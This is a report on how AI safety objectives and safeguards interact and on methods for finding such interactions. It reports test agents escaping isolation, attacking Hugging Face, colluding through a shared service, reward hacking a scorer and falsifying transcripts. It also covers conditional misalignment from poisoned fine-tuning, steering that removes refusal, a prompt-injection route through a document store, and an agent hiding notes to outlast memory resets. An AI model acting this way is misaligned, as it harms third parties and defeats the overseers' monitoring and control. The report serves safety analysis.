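In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including mixing the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations and training on ordinary conversations afterwards. They asked the eight questions in the usual way, then again with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code. They also retested the control with the legitimate purpose, using a cue that mentioned preparing materials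 for a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flawed code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% flawed code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Flawed code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Flawed code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
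| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | Near zero |

Mixing appears to work completely on the usual questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when flawed code made up 90% of its training data. With the cue, however, it gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the questions when flawed code made up only 20% of the data. Training on ordinary conversations afterwards worked much better. The rate with the cue was then 0.41%, which is small but still about ten times the rate without it.

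The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

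They also tested inoculation prompting, in which trainers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model has less reason to learn it as a general habit. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. After training on answers it had generated itself, the model still gave misaligned answers to the eight non-trivia questions 11.6% of the time under the same instruction, but never did so when instructed to give right answers. Training on another model's answers raised the 11.6% to 21.6%.

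These results matter for the invented company because it sells a coding agent. If its model had the same profile as GPT-4o in the first row of the table, and half of its customers' requests resembled the flawed examples, the average rate of bad answers would be about 11%. A test with ordinary questions would show less than 0.4%. The misalignment team's result would depend on an assumption about how customers phrase their requests, which the team might never have written down. The 11% would still measure bad answers to odd questions, not severe harm.

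### Cheating in Anthropic's own training

Few developers would deliberately train a model on flawed code, but reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, is much harder to avoid. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that this behaviour generalises readily beyond the tasks where a model learns it.

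In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for real models. They found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a remedy called inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the misalignment. Training on human feedback afterwards was less thorough and, according to Dubiński and colleagues, left the model misaligned in some contexts.

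This is better evidence for safety cases than the flawed-code result, because the bad behaviour arose from an ordinary weakness in training rather than a deliberately harmful dataset. However, it comes from one company's research on its own methods. Dubiński and colleagues could not test whether Anthropic's remedy left misalignment that appears only when a cue is present, but their small experiments suggest that it might leave a little. Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. In those experiments, both features reduced this hidden misalignment but did not remove it.

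### Disputes over emergent misalignment

Several studies in 2026 tested how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The results looked encouraging at first, because about 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

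Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again. They concluded that both the misalignment and the recovery are sensitive to superficial features of the data. They tested only one model, so other models might be less sensitive.

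The model showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongReject, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. It had become more likely to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its handling of harmful questions had hardly changed. A misuse team that repeated its refusal tests after the training would have found little wrong.

A different challenge comes from *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), which describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.88% (54 of 918) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% (47 of 1,039) after training on crude toilet-related preferences. An earlier study reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

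These numbers have two possible explanations, and both could be partly true. If the answers really were misaligned, side effects are a wider problem than the original experiments implied, since harmless data can cause them too. Or the eight questions and the automated judge may partly measure how odd a model has become. In that case, a rate of 5% is weak evidence of bad intentions, and some of the published rates overstate the danger.

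*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives some support to the doubts about measurement. The overall misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions. Two models with similar rates can behave very differently, and a model with a low rate can still have changed greatly in one behaviour. Fine-tuning also made all the models in the study less coherent and some of them less capable. This second side effect matters for a safety case because biology or cyber scores measured before fine-tuning may no longer be accurate.

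Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a lot from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong. Developers might one day use such predictions to decide what to retest after each round of training.

The disputes don't overturn the basic finding, since even the sceptical studies reproduced it. But they do undermine the use of published rates in a safety case. If something as trivial as the length of the answers can change the outcome, the company has to measure the effect in its own model with its own data.

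Filtering the data may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the flawed code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. If the invented company trained its monitor on text from the agent, the two might come to share a fault that nobody could find by reading the text.

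### Adjusting one behaviour inside the model

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without training it. In steering, they find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a behaviour such as refusal, then add or remove that direction while the model runs. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured what else this changes. It applied five steering methods to three small open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), steering against refusal, against bias and against hallucination (making things up). It then checked the effects on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety.

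Siu and colleagues use the word entanglement for a change in one safety behaviour that results from an intervention on another. For n datasets outside the behaviour they are steering, they define it as

entanglement = √[ (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n ],

where each d is the steered model's score on a dataset minus the original model's score. Suppose three other scores change by +2, −6 and +3 percentage points. Their plain average is about −0.3, which looks like nothing, whereas the entanglement is about 4 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. It also hides which way the scores moved, so a high figure may include improvements.

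Social behaviours, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, degraded most, with a loss of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case.

Two results are especially a problem for a company that assigns each behaviour to a different team. Steering Llama to rely on the text it was given, which any developer might want, left it much more biased and partly willing to answer harmful requests. In Qwen, an intervention that reduced implicit bias (stereotyped guesses in multiple-choice questions) could increase explicit bias (agreement with openly toxic statements). A company with a single "bias" objective might average the two scores and see no change.

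Removing refusal also made Llama much worse on explicit bias and everyday moral questions, but it barely changed Qwen's results on either. Jailbreaking a model, or getting it past its refusals, therefore does not always make it more toxic or less moral. Siu and colleagues conclude that the side effects depend on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

Refusal was also the behaviour that the researchers could change most, and they reduced it, as an attacker would. They did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had found that it makes a model refuse everything. The large effects of removing refusal are therefore better evidence of what happens after a successful attack than of the side effects of a safety improvement. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score even when it worked.

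These findings also affect tests in which researchers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. If misbehaviour then increases, the alteration may have directly weakened some other behaviour rather than revealed how the model behaves outside tests. Researchers can check by making an unrelated alteration of the same strength and seeing whether misbehaviour also increases.

### Whether the safety cost can be removed

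Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that at least one such side effect is avoidable. They steered three open models towards or away from three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and showing self-awareness. In many cases this made the models easier to jailbreak, although none of the behaviours is about harmful requests. Li and Kasneci then searched for the part of the steering direction that weakened refusal, and removed it. They required that the steering keep its intended effect and that the model not refuse more harmless requests than before.

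| Model | Successful attacks without steering | With steering | With corrected steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

These are averages over seven kinds of attack, three of which were not used in the search. The correction made both Qwen models safer than they were without any steering. On average, the intended effect became about 5% stronger in Qwen2.5-7B and 13% stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, but about 12% weaker in Qwen2.5-14B. Compared with the uncorrected steering, the correction increased refusals of harmless requests by at most about four percentage points.

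A simpler correction, removing the one direction that researchers already associate with refusal, was much less effective. In Qwen2.5-7B it reduced successful attacks only from 35.0% to 33.6%, so knowing roughly which mechanism is involved was not enough to fix the problem.

Li and Kasneci's result and SteeringSafety are compatible. Li and Kasneci removed a side effect that they had already identified and could measure, by constraining the search to preserve what they wanted to keep. When they dropped both constraints in an experiment on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. They describe the harmful part as separable but tightly entangled with the parts that produce the intended effect. The method does not protect behaviour that nobody thought to include in the constraints. A company that corrected its steering for jailbreaks would still have to check its effects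 on political views, flattery and other behaviours.

### A cyber test that became a cyberattack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows interactions at a much larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. It wanted to measure the models' full ability, which is also why the invented company's biologists used a model without refusal training.

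The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, so safety depended on isolating them, with some security monitoring as a backup. Each agent was supposed to work in its own environment, without access to the internet or the other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied it.

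On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in that service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

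The test belonged to the cyber objective, but the harm came from agents that went beyond their task, which belongs to misalignment. The agents needed cyber skill to get out of the test environment, and they would not have tried if they had respected its limits. This makes the incident a fairly clear case of a harm that needs elements of two objectives. OpenAI had warned in its Preparedness Framework that a model with strong cyber skills could get around safeguards, but the controls on this test still failed.

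OpenAI's reasoning was also circular. It relied on isolation to make it safe to test the models with the classifiers off, but isolation is only adequate against a model whose cyber ability is below some level, which the test was supposed to measure. A developer can avoid this by assuming before the test that the model will do very well and building isolation that could contain such a model.

The shared service is a real example of a shared cause. OpenAI needed one barrier between the agents and the internet and another between the agents themselves, but the same service gave the agents a way past both. Multiplying the two barriers' failure rates would have given far too low a chance of both failing. The technical report warns of "attack paths that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

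### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents were looking online for the solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. On either account, this was reward hacking, because the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. OpenAI had allowed long reasoning to measure the highest level of ability. Like switching off the classifiers, this made the cyber result more accurate but also made the test more dangerous.

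METR found that agents in the cyber evaluation had worked out how to generate the secret text that proves success without carrying out the required attack. They did not do so because they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the cheating would have succeeded. Cheating of this kind would make the cyber score too high, and deliberate underperformance would make it too low, so the score is valid only if the model is honest.

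Agents also tried to falsify the records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed, where the command shown was not the one the agent ran. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different logs, but a team that relies on transcripts as evidence would need to know which logs they come from.

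### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI traced much of the agents' conduct to training. Its staff reviewed earlier runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased as training went on. The model had sometimes earned rewards for probing, because the intended tools were broken and probing was the only way to finish. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

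OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the improvised messages grew out of this training. If so, training a frontier model for teamwork had the side effect of weakening the assumption that separate agents would stay separate. The evidence is less rigorous than in the small experiments because OpenAI analyzed the runs after they had finished and had no comparison model trained without the tool.

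CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs before July that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, for example, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

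In early July, after the agents' activity took the service down, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the messages were, and treated the event as a compromised server. An alignment team might have worried more that agents were cooperating against instructions, which repairing the server would not change.

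### How much weight the incident can bear

OpenAI stresses that its products have protections the test lacked. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software from its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

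These claims are plausible, and they are a reason not to treat the incident as a forecast for ordinary customers. But OpenAI made the estimates itself, with hindsight, and the agents in the old records were not trying to get past the reviewer or the new monitoring. Agents that spent days studying a scorer might also have studied the reviewer and the monitoring.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to look only at the days around the attack. They did not examine the training or the company's response, so the account of how the behaviour developed in training comes only from OpenAI. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to cover. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

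Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that dated back to April. Anthropic had weakened the boundary itself by misconfiguring the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents had to defeat their isolation. At both companies, the safety of a cyber test depended on a boundary that failed, so the Hugging Face incident is harder to dismiss as one company's bad luck.

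### Which interactions the evidence supports

The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of interaction:

| Kind | Best controlled evidence | Evidence from frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Flawed code, steering | Anthropic's study of its production training; OpenAI's review of its training runs |
| Dependent premise | Clean results that disappear when the questions contain a cue | Cyber tests that were safe only if isolation held, and valid only if agents did not cheat |
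| Shared cause | None in these experiments | One service that gave agents a way past two barriers |
| Uncovered combination | None in these experiments | Cyber skill together with a readiness to exceed the task |

The evidence is strongest for side effects, because controlled experiments and studies of real training had consistent results. The evidence for shared causes and uncovered combinations comes from a few incidents during internal tests, not from ordinary use by customers. None of these experiments or incidents combined biology with cyberattack, so the stolen protocol remains hypothetical.

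Researchers did not find some of the effects they looked for. Training on secure code did not cause misalignment, with or without a cue. Steering left reasoning almost unchanged. GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4.1, showed almost no hidden misalignment after training on flawed code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose (0.3% with the cue). Results for one model may not hold even for a closely related one, so a company can't safely assume that another model's results, whether alarming or reassuring, apply to its own.

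The evidence also can't provide the numbers the company needs for its calculation. Researchers choose interventions they expect to have side effects, and companies investigate the tests that go wrong, so neither gives a rate for all training runs or all tests. The Hugging Face incident shows that barriers around a frontier model can fail for a common reason. To combine its three safeguards, the invented company would need to know what share of failures has a common cause, which the incident doesn't show.

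## Listing the interactions that could matter

The invented company can't test every combination of its objectives and safeguards, so it first needs a list of candidate interactions. Each candidate should describe a route to harm in a sentence, such as "the agent steals a laboratory protocol and uses it to solve a problem it could not solve alone", and name the objectives and safeguards involved. The several procedures for producing such a list all start from a description of the system, so a mistake in the description carries through to the list. Analysts who think of the agent as a model without web access will not list the theft of the protocol, whichever procedure they use.

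### An interaction matrix

The procedure that takes the least effort needs only a list of objectives and safeguards and a meeting of people who together know every item on it. They write the items down the side of a table and again along the top. For each cell, they ask whether the item in that row can cause, worsen, hide or weaken the item in that column.

A row for an objective stands for the ability or behaviour that the objective concerns, even at a level that passed its test. The stolen protocol needed only passing levels of both cyber skill and biology, so a team that considered only failed objectives would leave that cell empty. A row for a safeguard stands for the safeguard together with the training or equipment behind it. For five of the agent's items, the result might be:

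| Row | Biology | Cyberattack | Misalignment | Refusal training | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | – | None found | None found | Weaken: dangerous questions look like ordinary laboratory work | Weaken: a monitor built for cyberattack may not recognise dangerous biology |
| Cyberattack | Cause: a stolen protocol supplies missing knowledge | – | Worsen: an agent that exceeds its task can reach more systems | None found | Weaken: the agent could alter the records the monitor reads |
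| Misalignment | Hide: the agent fails the test on purpose | Hide: the agent fails the test on purpose | – | Weaken: the agent refuses only when it suspects a test | Weaken: the agent leaves its plan out of its reasoning |
| Refusal training | Hide: refusals in a test look like inability | Hide: refusals in a test look like inability | Worsen: narrow training changes other behaviour | – | Weaken: the agent learns not to mention pathogens |
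| Monitor | Worsen: minor thefts pass, including useful ones | None found | Hide: if training punishes what the monitor flags, the agent learns to conceal it | None found | – |

An interaction may run in only one direction. Cyber skill can supply what the agent lacks in biology, but the team found no way for biology skill to help with a cyberattack. If the team had discussed "biology and cyberattack" as a single pair and the biologists had spoken first, it might have moved on before finding the interaction.

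"Cause" usually marks an uncovered combination, and "hide" usually marks a dependent premise. In a safeguard's row, "worsen" or "weaken" often marks a side effect. A shared cause is easier to miss because it may not be one of the listed items. For example, one well-disguised request can get past both the refusal training and the monitor, although neither safeguard affects the other. The team should therefore add rows for anything outside the list that several items face or rely on, such as an attacker's wording or a shared software service. Any item whose row shows it weakening two safeguards may be a shared cause.

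The cells should contain descriptions, not numbers. The team has no data from which to calculate a correlation between two risks, and if it entered a figure such as 0.6, readers would take it for a measurement.

The work grows quickly with the number of items. For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, twice as many directed cells, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples:

| Items | Pairs | Directed cells | Triples |
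|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 1,140 |

At ten minutes a cell, five items take a little over three hours. Twenty items take about 63 hours, and their triples take another 190. Teams therefore have a reason to keep the list short, but leaving out an item also leaves out every cell that involves it. The matrix above omits the isolated machine. Adding it would create ten new cells, including one for whether cyber skill can weaken isolation, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

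The stolen protocol is a triple because it needs the skill to steal a document, the ability to use it, and a monitor that lets minor thefts pass. The matrix lists it as two separate entries in the biology column, and somebody has to notice that they belong to one route. Reading down each column for entries that could combine is an easy way to find some of the triples without checking them all.

### Deciding which cells to look at first

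Fifteen of the 20 cells contain something, which is a common problem with this procedure. People can imagine some connection between almost any two items, so the team needs rules for choosing. It can start with items that share something:

- a capability, such as reading and writing files, which the agent needs both to steal a document and to help with laboratory work;
- a safeguard, such as the monitor, because one gap in it affects every objective that relies on it;
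- a data source, such as training text that the agent and the monitor have in common;
- a team, because people who designed two tests may have made the same mistake in both.

The last of these identifies shared mistakes but doesn't help find routes between teams, such as the one involving the stolen protocol. The company should therefore also prioritize pairs in which one item's output can be the other's input, whichever teams are responsible for them.

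The company should not drop a pair just because both items passed their own tests, or an event just because it falls short of severe harm. Those rules would remove the most important candidates, such as the stolen protocol, where both items passed and the theft of one document is minor in itself. Before dropping a minor event, the company should ask what somebody could do next with the result. It should also keep a record of dropped candidates and the reasons, because a new tool or a weaker safeguard may make one of them matter again.

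### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the whole system comes with a method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence. "Control" in STPA means any command or constraint that one part of a system applies to another. The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
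2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Each "yes" is an unsafe control action.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen. The explanations are called loss scenarios.

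*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a safety case sketch that Tomek Korbak and colleagues had published earlier that year. In the sketch, an AI company has an untrusted agent do research on the company's secret code, and argues that its safeguards would stop the agent from leaking the code.

Mylius follows one loss, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. The hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to somebody outside the company. One command in the control structure lets the "blue team", the staff who maintain the safeguards, shut the agent down. Applying the four questions to this command gives four unsafe control actions: the team does not shut the agent down during a leak, shuts it down when there is no leak, shuts it down too late, or keeps it shut down for too long.

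Mylius then asked why the team might act too late. In the resulting loss scenario, the team detects an attempted leak but lets the agent continue under closer monitoring because of competitive pressure to finish important research, and the leak succeeds. This happens partly because the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring is safe enough, the security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, and whoever decides underestimates the damage from a leak compared with the harm from a delay.

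Another scenario is an interaction between two technical parts. The company resets the agent's memory between tasks so that it cannot build up a plan, but the agent also has permission to edit files. Even though the reset and the file permissions both work as designed, the agent can make small changes to those files to leave itself notes that survive the reset.

Mylius reports that the analysis identified a number of new causes, and argues that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have missed these causes in a full case. Mylius also worked from a published description rather than a real company's system. Still, the delayed shutdown looks less hypothetical after June 2026, when OpenAI staff advised that a cyber test did not need to stop. The reported reason was a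 misunderstanding of what the agents were doing, not commercial pressure. In STPA, this is a flaw in the process model, meaning a controller's beliefs about the thing it controls.

For the invented agent, analysts would start with the hazard that an unauthorised person obtains a working method for growing a pathogen. They would then consider commands such as the monitor's order to stop the agent. Asking what happens if the monitor does not give that order would lead them to thefts too small to trigger it, and then to the theft of the protocol. They could find this interaction without first thinking of combining biology with cyberattack, as long as someone had listed the hazard.

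STPA is less useful for finding side effects of training. Mylius treats the model as one box in the diagram and covers only its deployment. Analysts could add the training team and its commands, such as "train the model to refuse", but only experiments would show how that training affects the model's other behaviour.

### What STPA costs, and whether AI can do it

Critics object that STPA takes too much work for companies that release models every few months. Mylius replies by citing a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months analysed the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement about the incidents depends on hindsight, and the service was conventional software whose parts the engineers could describe. Much of the first analysis can be reused when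 the company studies another threat or a new deployment, so later analyses take less work.

STPA also breaks the work into small, well-defined questions, so Mylius expects that language models could do more of it than they could in an unstructured discussion. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a risk of this by applying STPA to an AI-assisted STPA tool. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, two parts of an analysis from different versions of the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a system description altered to steer the analysis.

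These hazards matter more when the system under analysis is a capable AI model. If the invented company used its own agent to list the ways the agent could cause harm, the list would depend on the agent's honesty, which is also in question. A different model would be better, though it might miss similar things. People should at least check the cells where a model reports finding nothing, because a wrongly empty cell is easier to overlook than a mistaken entry.

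### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues start from characteristics of the AI system, which they call aspects, rather than from losses. Aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biochemistry; affordances, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet; and impact domains, the parts of the world it could harm. Assessors go through a taxonomy of these aspects and look for hazards close to each.

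In one technique, bottleneck analysis, assessors raise one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the invented agent, they might hold its knowledge of biology fixed and raise its access to private documents, which would readily lead them to the stolen protocol. But because they raise only one aspect at a time, they could miss a harm that appears only when two aspects rise together.

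In a separate step, assessors take each pair of aspects and ask whether together they could enable a new route to harm, amplify an existing one or change its nature. They record the answers in what Wisakanto and colleagues call an Aspect Interaction Matrix, and write a new scenario for each interaction that seems important. For three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination. Their example is a system that combines strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computers.

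Assessors then describe how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system or backwards from the harm. One of the routes that Wisakanto and colleagues describe concerns an AI system that answers questions with the help of a store of documents:

1. The system can take in documents from outside.
2. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions.
3. The system adds the document to its store.
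4. Later, while answering a routine question, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
5. It sends sensitive data to somebody who should not have it, which harms people's privacy.

Taking in documents and sending data are both ordinary functions, and the harm comes from the route between them. To estimate how likely the harm is, assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps along the route, each conditional on the steps before it. They may use evidence from other tests. For example, if a red team got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors could count that as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real conditions.

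Suppose the invented company estimates a 50% chance that somebody plants such a document in a customer's store during the year, a 30% chance that the agent then follows the instructions, and an 80% chance that the data then gets out. The result is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 12%,

or odds of about 1 to 7. That falls in the highest of the framework's nine likelihood bands, which runs from 1:1 to 1:10. The assessors also choose one of six levels of severity, and a leak from one customer would probably be near the bottom. A standard table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the first estimate were 20% and the last 50%, the answer would be 3%, which is in a lower band. The bands are broad, but a plausible change in two guesses can still move a route from one to another.

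Wisakanto and colleagues offer protocols of different depths, and only the deeper ones analyze aspects in combination. A company could therefore complete a light assessment correctly without considering a single pair. The summary shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, not a total. This avoids hiding a severe route in an average, but it makes ten moderate routes look the same as one. The company would still have to add up the risks before comparing the total with its limit.

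Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough assessment with their framework needs specialists from several fields, and that the examples in the taxonomy may keep assessors from thinking of unusual risks. They describe their spreadsheet tool as an early version in initial user testing, so there is little evidence yet on how many interactions it helps people find.

### Red teaming without a preset category

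Red teams usually look for a particular kind of failure, such as help with weapons. In open-ended red teaming, they look for risks that nobody has listed, or for new routes to listed risks. The invented company might give the agent, with the tools and safeguards it is sold with, to a biologist, a network specialist, a former fraud investigator and two customers. It would ask them to spend two weeks looking for any route to severe harm, and to write down each promising route even if they could not complete it.

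Unlike people filling in a table, the testers work with the agent itself, so they can notice things nobody would have thought to include. A team filling in a matrix for OpenAI's cyber test would probably not have listed "the service that supplies software", but somebody watching the agents could have seen them using it to exchange messages. However, nobody knows how much the testers have covered. If they find nothing, it may be because there is nothing to find or because they spent the two weeks testing the wrong things.

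Few companies promise to look for unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. To score how developers identify unknown risks, they looked for commitments to both an internal and an external process before deployment, with details of the team's time, access and expertise. A new route to a known kind of harm would count as an unknown risk. One of their examples is a model that can take in much longer texts and so becomes better at tasks it has never seen. A model that learns from a stolen protocol would raise a similar concern.

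Nine of the 12 frameworks scored 0% on this, and none scored above 10%. Amazon, G42 and Nvidia came closest to a commitment. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks". OpenAI went further in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, where it promised a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and described its own list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed contains no such promise.

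Finding a new risk also helps little if nobody acts on it. No framework scored above 10% on using red-team findings to update the company's account of how harm could happen. A company could follow such a framework exactly and still not add the stolen protocol to the list after a tester discovered it. Meta's framework was the strongest on looking for new risks after release and responding to them.

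These scores measure what companies promised in their published frameworks, not what they did. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because the assessment covered only frameworks. Several companies, including Anthropic in February 2026, have revised their frameworks since the scoring. The scores show that outsiders could hold companies to almost no commitment to look for unknown risks, but companies may still have looked for them.

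### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Cost | Good coverage of | Weak coverage of | What people have to think of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction matrix | A few hours for five items, then rising quickly | Pairs of listed items | Triples, and anything not on the list | The items and the content of each cell |
| STPA | Two part-time engineers for five months in Google's pilot | Commands, feedback, staff and management | Side effects inside the model | The hazards and the reasons for unsafe commands |
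| Adapted probabilistic risk assessment | Adjustable, but high for the versions that include interactions | Many kinds of capability and harm | Detail on any one route | The routes and the probability of each step |
| Open-ended red teaming | Depends on the time and access the company gives | Surprises in the system as it runs | Rare events, and harms too dangerous to try | What to try next |

Every procedure depends on imagination, but at different steps. STPA's questions lead its user to "a late shutdown", but the user still has to think of commercial pressure as the reason. A red teamer has no such questions to follow but can learn from what the agent does. Mylius recommends that companies run a pilot, compare the results with their existing list of hazards, and record the cost and the new scenarios found. Published results from a few such pilots would be a better basis for choosing a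 procedure than the table above.

A small company could reasonably begin with the matrix, use STPA on the two or three worst hazards, and keep some time for open-ended red teaming. Red teamers who see the matrix first will tend to focus on the interactions it highlights, so at least some of them should work without seeing it.

### When to stop

A sceptical manager might say that this work never ends. General-purpose agents have countless uses, each new tool adds more combinations, and a team paid to find interactions will keep finding them. Work on the four-hundredth cell may also take time away from repairing a known fault in the monitor. The manager has a point, and Wisakanto and colleagues agree that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm.

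Their answer is that assessors must write down why they think they have looked far enough at one aspect before they go on to the next. How far is enough depends on the aspect and the information available. A reviewer can then judge whether those reasons are good, even without being able to check that the list is complete.

The invented company could write its rule before it starts:

- Every directed cell contains a route or a reason why the team found none.
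- The team has considered every triple in which at least two items share a capability, safeguard, data source or team.
- Nine consecutive sessions, with different people in each, have produced no new route to severe harm.
- The team reopens the list whenever the agent gets a new tool, a new safeguard or further training.

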